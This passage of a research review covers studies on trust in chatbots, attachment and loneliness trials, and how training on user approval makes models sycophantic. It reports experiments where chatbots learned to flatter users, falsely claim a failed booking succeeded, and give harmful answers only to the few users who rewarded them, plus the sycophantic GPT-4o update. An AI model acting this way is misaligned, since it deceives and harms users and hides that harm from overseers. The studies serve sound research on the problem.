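Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which interventions improved appropriate reliance, five in which they worsened it and six with no clear effect. Prompts to think and second opinions were among the more successful interventions, while displays of uncertainty and most kinds of explanation made no difference. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* adds a third approach, teaching users about AI's limits in advance. Jones and colleagues achieved the clearest improvement by telling people the right answers, but a chatbot maker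 can rarely do that because users usually ask questions whose answers nobody has checked.

### The argument against calibrating trust

In October 2026, Benk and Sokol argued that researchers rely too much on trust calibration as a goal. The hiker in their example, who was hurt after following correct advice about the shorter path, had well-calibrated trust in the AI tool's answer, but this says little about whether she made a good decision. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

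1. Calibrating trust requires a known right answer and stable goals.
2. These exist in "small-world" problems, where the options, the possible outcomes and the person's goals are known.
3. Many decisions that people now bring to AI are "large-world" problems, in which some of these are unknown or change as the person thinks.
4. To measure calibration in such cases, researchers have to replace the real problem with a narrower one that has a right answer.
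5. So well-calibrated trust is not a good general test of whether AI helps people decide.

Benk and Sokol add that trusting an adviser is only one way to deal with uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back, or followed a rule she made before setting out. They want AI tools not only to recommend an answer, but also to help people work out their goals and options and then choose how to decide.

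Benk and Sokol argue that a better definition of calibration works only after someone has settled what the user wants, which is often the hard part. They cite Guo and colleagues (2024), who define good reliance as what a perfectly rational person would do with the same information and known goals. Under this definition, a researcher could, for example, score each hiking path by both time and risk of injury. The tool's advice would then count as bad for a hiker who cared mainly about safety, and she should have trusted it less.

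A stronger reply is that people must still decide how far to trust the tool, but at an earlier stage, where mistakes are harder to see. Suppose a tool helps someone list their goals and options as they consider leaving a job. That person still has to judge whether the list is fair, and a tool built to please them could leave out the options they would dislike. Benk and Sokol also offer no experiment showing that their approach leads to better decisions, and they acknowledge that people find it hard to call a decision good when it ends in injury.

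Benk and Sokol's argument limits where calibration scores are meaningful. They accept that calibration is valuable for well-defined problems, and their argument does not show that it is the wrong aim for drug doses, tax rules or computer code. The limit matters because good calibration on factual questions does not show that people trust the right systems for personal advice.

### Why rarer errors can be harder to catch

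As models improve, they make fewer errors, but people may catch a smaller share of those that remain. In the earlier example, the AI was right on 80 of 100 questions, and the selective person gained by sometimes overruling it. Suppose a better AI is right on 98, including 59 of the 60 that the person first gets right. It can correct the person on 39 questions and mislead them on only one.

If this person accepts and resists corrections at the same rates as before, they get about 94 answers right, whereas always following the AI would give them 98. With the weaker AI, using their own judgment gained them five right answers. If they always followed the stronger AI, they would catch none of its errors, but they would have 2 wrong answers instead of the earlier 15, which is much better unless the remaining errors were especially serious.

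A good record also makes an assistant's errors more persuasive. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant ended by arguing against the answer that each student had most confidently got right. Among students who had learned the right answers along the way, 67% gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been right four times before, compared with 21% if it had been wrong four times. When the assistant stated its answer without arguing for it, the figures were 25% and 6%. Four questions are a short record, and someone who has used a chatbot for a year may trust it even more.

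Better models may also make most of their remaining errors on difficult questions, where few users know enough to notice. In the first two experiments, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded students of true answers more often than false ones (84% against 57%) on questions they felt sure about. On the questions they were least sure about, it was no more persuasive when its answer was true.

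Checking also becomes less rewarding as an AI becomes more accurate. Someone who spends a minute checking each answer will find an error about every five minutes if the AI is right 80% of the time, but only about every 17 hours if it is right 99.9% of the time. Few people would keep checking for that long, even if the one wrong answer might be about a medicine dose.

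## Month-long experiments on attachment and wellbeing

Any loneliness caused by talking to a chatbot every evening may take weeks to appear, too long for the short experiments described so far to detect. Since 2025, several teams have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot, or to stop using one, for five days to four weeks. In the most detailed trial, the features that made a chatbot more appealing did not improve users' wellbeing. In two others, people who used AI more ended up lonelier than those who used it less. There is also good evidence that a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a day or a week.

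### A chatbot with adjustable friendliness

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to match the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Every weekday for four weeks, each person talked for 5 to 10 minutes with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Some versions were cold and formal, while the friendlier ones, which Kirk and colleagues call "relationship-seeking", joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in getting to know the user.

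The researchers set the level of friendliness by changing the model's internal calculations. A language model turns the text of a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers before it picks the next word. Kirk and colleagues generated about 16,000 examples that paired a friendly reply with a distant reply to the same message. From these they trained one more list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the activations at a middle layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant replies more likely:

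New activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how friendly the model is. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its friendliest, and at −1 it is at its coldest. Each person kept one setting (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for the whole month.

The researchers steered the chatbot's friendliness rather than instructing it to be friendly or cold, because users can undo such instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked the chatbot halfway through to change its style, its friendliness stayed almost constant under strong steering but shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale under written instructions.

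Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British government policy. The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100:

| What people reported | Difference with the friendly versions |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
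| They felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| They saw it as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| They were sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| They relied on it | +2.7 |
| They were comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| They expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People therefore enjoyed the friendly versions more without finding them more useful. The extra enjoyment also faded, from an 11-point lead in engagement over the cold versions in the first conversation to 4 points by the twentieth, a fall of 62%. The friendly versions became less engaging at about the same rate as the cold ones became more engaging. If both trends had continued linearly, the gap would have closed in two to three more weeks.

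People also preferred moderate friendliness to the maximum. Engagement ratings and measures of attachment, an emotional bond with the chatbot, both peaked at a friendliness setting of 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as friendly as a setting of 0.28, so commercial chatbots were already closer to the peak than to the cold versions.

The steering also affected sycophancy. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the friendliest, though these settings went somewhat beyond the range used in the trial. Some of what people enjoyed may therefore have been the model agreeing with them.

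### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together. Someone who enjoys a café goes back, and stops going if the coffee gets worse. But one can change without the other, as when a smoker who barely enjoys cigarettes any more still craves them.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot each day, and wanting by how strongly people agreed each Friday that they felt sad their conversations had finished for the week. Over the month, people found the friendly chatbots less engaging but felt sadder about the conversations ending. Average sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster with the friendlier ones. People's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a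 week.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot permanently rather than for a weekend. The trend may therefore reflect that loss more than a craving that built up over the month. This does not explain why people with friendly chatbots were sadder than people with cold ones, since everyone was about to lose theirs.

The researchers also measured behavior by letting people at the end of the study either finish immediately or spend some of their own time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high. This comparison is only suggestive because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Within the month-long trial, people with friendly chatbots were not significantly more likely to say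 goodbye than people with cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by how their own ratings changed during the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45% | 14% |
| Liking fell | 23% | 18% |

The researchers treat the 23% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing early signs of dependency. They estimate that this pattern develops in roughly 25% of people who use a friendly chatbot and 21% of people who use a cold one, or one more person for every 23 who use a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one. When they compare people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly chatbot to people who discussed policy with a cold one, the estimate is one more person in every 11.

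These figures come from sorting people only by the direction of their changes, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone in distress. They therefore do not mean that one user in 23 becomes addicted. The evidence for the first estimate is also modest (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test), but it does show that a friendlier style can make this mismatch more common and that users' enjoyment would be a poor way to detect it.

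After a month, the friendly versions had not measurably improved wellbeing compared with the cold ones. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social connection into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects on either score. People felt a little better straight after talking to a friendly chatbot, but this benefit shrank over the month.

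The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). They had also relied on the chatbot more and told it more about themselves. Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional health between people who discussed emotional topics and those who had used the chatbot only once, so the emotional conversations may have failed to help rather than caused harm.

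Everyone in the month-long trial used some version of the chatbot, so the trial shows the effects of friendliness but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

### Adding and removing chatbots

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Those asked to talk to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the others, and they ate more dinners alone.

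In the trial of 12,365 participants, the chatbot group also rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). A company that asked these users to rate each chat would have seen no sign in the ratings that anything was wrong.

The direction of these effects is clearer than their practical importance, because a trial this large can detect very small changes. Fréget and colleagues calculated in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the plan they published before the trial, that 8,000 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. Few people would notice a change that small in their own lives, though it could matter across millions of users.

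The plan predicted that daily conversations might either help people sort out their feelings and give them the confidence to see others, or encourage them to dwell on their problems and take the place of human company. The results fit the second prediction better. Fréget told Fortune that some conversations may have reinforced grievances, leaving people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

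The AI may not have caused all of this. The control group did not write a diary or talk to a friend every day, so the trial cannot separate the effect of talking to AI from the effect of thinking about personal problems for a month. The people who talked to AI also did so because researchers had asked them to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) finds that having the choice matters, so people who turn to a chatbot when they feel the need might do better than those who do so as a daily task.

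Another trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked AI assistants for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks (p = 0.03). For someone of average loneliness, that is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The group also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. Their mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

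Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people were still answering. Dropout is the trial's main weakness. In the main trial, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. People in the two-week group could earn $80 for complying, while the others could earn less than $6. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison would be biased. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout and got similar results, but they could adjust only for what they knew about the people who left. The trial also included only people who had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and people who depended heavily on it might have refused.

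The two trials support each other, since adding personal conversations with AI increased loneliness and removing AI reduced it. Most of the people in the American trial were not looking for a friend in ChatGPT, so a chatbot may displace human contact by answering questions that people would otherwise have asked each other. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with the games, and a month later the games had proved more habit-forming. But the trial had too few people to detect effects as small as those in the larger trials.

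### Three weeks of flattery

The short experiments on sycophancy did not show whether people would keep trusting a flattering chatbot, and most compared flattery only with criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed both gaps in a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Every other day, participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group used no chatbot.

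By the end, people who used the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask close friends and family. They also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot.

They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation, but the explanation remains tentative because they did not randomly vary how understood people felt.

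In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Fifty-five percent chose the flattering chatbot, the style that left users a little less content with their friends in the three-week experiment. They tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

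People felt slightly more understood over time in this trial, but less understood over time in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The difference may come from the chatbots, since one flattered people and the other offered friendship. It may also come from the topics, since half of the people in the British trial discussed government policy, which gives a chatbot few chances to seem understanding.

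### Relief from loneliness over hours and days

The best-known evidence that chatbots can help is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. In one of their experiments, people felt significantly less lonely after talking to a chatbot for 15 minutes, about the same improvement as after talking to another person. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend* describes a further experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, a helpful one that showed no empathy reduced it a little, and a helpful, friendly and empathetic one reduced it most.

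De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long study in which about 1,100 people rated their loneliness daily from 1 to 100. One group talked every day to a companion the researchers had built. De Freitas reports in To Vima that loneliness fell by an average of 16 points among those who used it, which is a large change. Participants valued the conversations, and one said it felt "really amazing" to have someone, or something, listen.

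These experiments and the longer trials measured different things. People can rate themselves as much less lonely just after a kind conversation, even if they have no more friends than before. Fréget and colleagues asked people after four weeks how often they lacked companionship or felt left out. De Freitas and colleagues, as quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, limit their claim to "momentary feelings of loneliness" over a day and a week, so the longer trials do not contradict it.

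According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, 296 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short daily journal. The researchers designed Sam to be an ideal, supportive friend. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that students felt less bad straight after texting either Sam or a person, but only those who texted a person were less lonely after two weeks. Those who texted Sam were as lonely as those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

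The journal group makes this result more informative than a comparison of a chatbot with a person alone, because it shows that Sam had no detectable benefit beyond that of a minute of writing. The comparison with fellow students was less even because the human pairs met in person at the start, as Metko notes in a summary of the trial. A new student may also run into a texting partner from the same campus at lunch, which Sam could not match by sending better messages.

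People with fewer chances to meet others may benefit more from a chatbot. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. This is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups, since people often join such programmes when they feel at their worst and might have improved anyway. But the large trials have mostly studied general samples of adults or active ChatGPT users, and their averages could hide a real benefit to housebound people.

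### Heavy use and loneliness

The results so far come mainly from comparing groups that researchers assigned at random. People decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot, so findings about heavy users don't come from random assignment.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of both kinds. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Four of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, which separately analysed its own usage logs.

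The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, after adjusting for how long they used it. The revised version reports no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic. The earlier adjustment was risky because the assigned voice affected how long people used the chatbot. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those using text averaged 4.4. At 6 minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares unusually keen text users with typical voice users, which undoes the benefit of random assignment.

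People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier after four weeks, saw other people less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting levels. This does not establish that using the chatbot caused the differences, because other things could have changed during the study. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more as a result.

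In the American trial, Zhao and colleagues found no relationship between how much people used chatbots each day and how much they benefited from stopping. This also counts against the idea that each extra minute with a chatbot makes people lonelier, since the heaviest users should then have gained most. However, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more.

On average, participants in Fang and colleagues' study became slightly less lonely over the month and spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone used the chatbot, so either change could have come from holidays or the season. Most participants were far from dependent on the chatbot. Their average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

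*Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained use of chatbots for company predicted lower wellbeing, and that less contact with other people appeared to account for the link.

In a 2026 paper in *Psychological Science*, Folk and Dunn used a 12-month panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, to study how turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and how loneliness predicts turning to AI. Unlike a single survey, a panel can show which change came first. But Zhao and colleagues cite the paper among the studies that cannot separate the effects of AI from existing differences in people's social lives. For example, a man who is about to move to a new city might start using a companion app before he becomes lonely, and the move would have caused both.

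### Whether these trials measured trust

Most of these studies measured attachment, reliance or loneliness, and only Fang and colleagues report results from a questionnaire on trust. The growing attachment in the British trial does not show that trust grew, because someone can be sad to lose a chatbot whose advice they would never follow.

Some of the measures are closely related to trust, however. One comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Only some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations or knew facts about the user.

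| Trial | Measure closest to trust | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Comfort sharing personal thoughts, and reliance | 2.5 and 2.7 points higher (out of 100) with friendly chatbots |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Inclination to seek advice from the chatbot instead of close friends and family | Moved 0.37 points (on a 7-point scale) towards the flattering chatbot, compared with the neutral one |
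| Akbulut and colleagues | How competent the chatbot seemed | Rose with repeated use, mostly regardless of what the chatbot knew about the user |
| Fang and colleagues | Trust questionnaire at the end | Higher among people who were more dependent |

Telling a chatbot something private makes a person vulnerable, so comfort with sharing is arguably part of trust. In the British trial, people were more comfortable sharing with friendlier chatbots, even though they found them no more helpful and were no healthier for using them. The effect was small, but it is the most direct sign from a long randomised trial that friendliness alone can make people more willing to be vulnerable. Comfort was already fairly high, averaging 68 out of 100 across all versions.

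The chatbot's friendliness affected reliance less than the topic did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed policy. The reliance questions probably explain part of this gap, because they asked whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice or wished they could discuss their problems with it, and a debate about government policy offers little advice to act on.

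The result from Akbulut and colleagues suggests that familiarity can also make a chatbot seem more capable. Five days gave people little chance to confirm that its relationship advice was good. The increase may not last. In the British trial, helpfulness ratings held steady over a month for the chatbots overall and fell among people who discussed emotional topics.

The link Fang and colleagues found between trust and dependence is harder to interpret because they measured trust only once, after four weeks. They cannot tell whether trust or dependence came first, or whether people who liked AI from the start scored high on both. People who thought the chatbot was concerned about their feelings socialised more with others, while people who thought it shared their feelings were more dependent on it. These patterns come from exploratory analyses of many traits at once, but if they hold up, believing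 that a chatbot cares need not lead to isolation.

The British trial could answer the question about trust with two additions. Researchers could survey participants on performance trust and moral trust every Friday. After four weeks, they could tell a random half that the friendly version had left its users no better off than the cold one, then measure trust again. If trust in the friendly chatbot fell only in that half, this would mean people had trusted it partly because they believed it was good for them. If trust stayed the same in both halves, it would depend on something else, such as enjoying the conversations.

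## Experiments on models trained to win users' approval

Developers use people's ratings of earlier chatbot answers to train new models. Short experiments found that people often trust flattering answers more. If they also rate those answers more highly, training can make the next model more flattering. Recent studies suggest that the preference for flattering answers is weak on average but strong in some personal conversations.

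### How approval enters a model

A language model first learns to predict text. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers. Next comes reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains. The model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Approval can enter the scores in three steps:

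1. People compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one, or users give answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. A second model, called a reward model, learns from these judgments to predict which answers people will like.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

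Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

Chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose a man asks whether he was right in a quarrel, and the chatbot could send either a flattering or a candid reply. The reward depends on how accurate and how pleasant each reply is. The numbers in this example are invented:

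| Reply | Accuracy | Pleasantness | Reward if both count equally | Reward if accuracy counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher than the candid one whenever accuracy counts for less than 60% of the reward. A more tactful candid reply, with a pleasantness of 0.6, would score 0.75 even with equal weights, which is higher than the flattering reply's score.

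Training can greatly magnify a small preference. With equal weights, the flattering reply leads by 0.1, which means that people would choose it only 52.5% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what ideal training would do with such a lead:

New probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly the developer trains for reward. A model that flattered the man 30% of the time before training would do so 54% of the time with β = 10 and 90% of the time with β = 30. If accuracy counted for 70% of the reward, flattery would instead fall to 14% with β = 10 and 2% with β = 30.

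### Whether people's ratings favour agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from the AI company Anthropic's training data for 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no feature changed an answer's chances by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

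Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, a chatbot Anthropic released in 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. Bare corrections may therefore score poorly partly because they don't explain the mistake.

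Training against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so training for approval was not the only cause.

Shapira and colleagues tested more recent, publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On about 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

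The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of candidate replies grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where the reward model gave agreement higher scores, and less often on the others. The same procedure can therefore make a chatbot more or less honest, depending on which replies the reward model scores higher.

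Agreement is often appropriate, however, and counting all of it as flattery would exaggerate the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used an AI grader, which matched human judgments about 92% of the time, on three collections of human preferences. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

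| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Paid raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. These results count against the idea that people generally reward flattery. But the largest figure in the table is for people on Chatbot Arena who made invalid claims about morals or relationships, a situation similar to that of the man and his quarrel.

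As a possible reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually rate answers to their own questions, as do users who press a thumbs-up button. The collections also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish the conjecture.

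Removing flattering answers from the training data may not stop a model from becoming sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can become more sycophantic even when the preferred answers agree with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.93% against 6.41%). When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time. The signal that teaches sycophancy may be spread thinly across many examples that look harmless individually.

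Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not necessarily solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour flattery. They then trained a small model with judges instructed to emphasise or suppress these values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values chosen at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

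### Training on users' own reactions

Paid raters are expensive, but companies can collect users' reactions for almost nothing. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on those reactions. Language models played the users and gave positive or negative feedback, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on the results.

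The chatbots learned within a few rounds to mislead or indulge users when doing so earned better feedback. In one setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from what they had written about themselves, and gave them harmful answers while behaving normally with everyone else.

This kind of targeting would be hard for outsiders to notice. The other 98% of users would have good reason to trust the chatbot and might recommend it to friends, so a survey of average trust would barely reflect the harm. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed little or no change. Training on paid raters' judgments carries less of this risk because the model usually has no information about which rater will judge its answer.

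Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both remedies worked only partly. One chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed travel booking had succeeded. After filtering, it stopped lying about bookings but began to discourage users from booking at all.

No real people took part, and the researchers deliberately chose situations in which bad answers could earn good feedback. The experiments therefore show what training can produce when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do so. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns).

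Training for engagement can succeed with real users. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta refined its chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. Trained raters ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta trained reward models on these rankings. In week-long tests on users, seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

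Meta relied mainly on the trained raters because users' reactions were noisy. It used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep talking only to select training examples. A week of usage data cannot show whether the people who talked more were better off, and the month-long trials suggest that people who talk more are not always better off.

### Training for warmth

A developer may also train a chatbot to be warm because users like warmth, without intending to make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether such training reduces accuracy anyway. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies. This training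 used no ratings, so it separates the effect of training for warmth from the effect of training for approval.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. The original models' error rates had ranged from 4% to 35%:

| Questions | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
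| Trivia | 4.9 |

The rise averaged 7.4 points across all tasks and models. It reached 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness. It reached 11 points when the user stated a false belief, so the models were less likely to correct the people who most needed it.

Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible. Three of the models were also trained the same way on replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals to 13 points lower. Apart from the smallest model on the knowledge test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the increase in errors.

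Simply instructing a model to be warmer had smaller and less consistent effects. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that making a model warmer always reduces accuracy, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. The five models they studied date from 2024, and companies may use more careful training. But the results agree with Kirk and colleagues' finding that steering a model towards friendliness also made it more sycophantic.

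### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". In the second, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

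OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the quarrel example, this would be like reducing the weight on accuracy from 70% to 50%, which would make the flattering reply score higher even though neither reply had changed.

The checks before release gave mixed signals:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
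| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

A few expert testers had a poor impression of an OpenAI update that had good scores. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers had noticed a problem that users' approval did not reveal.

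By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

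These accounts are valuable because companies rarely explain such failures in detail, but they do not prove that the thumbs-up data caused the problem. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a test of removing only the new reward. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

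### Rewarding what happens later

If immediate ratings are the problem, a developer could ask people to rate advice after they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with chatbots that gave advice about what to buy, where to eat and which course to take. In the shopping task, the customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, but only the chatbot could see the features of the three products.

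A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy, and compared the service of two chatbots. In one version of the training, it judged them right after deciding. In the other, which Liang and colleagues call "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution.

They scored the benefit to the customer as follows:

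- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that did not meet the customer's requirement scored −1.
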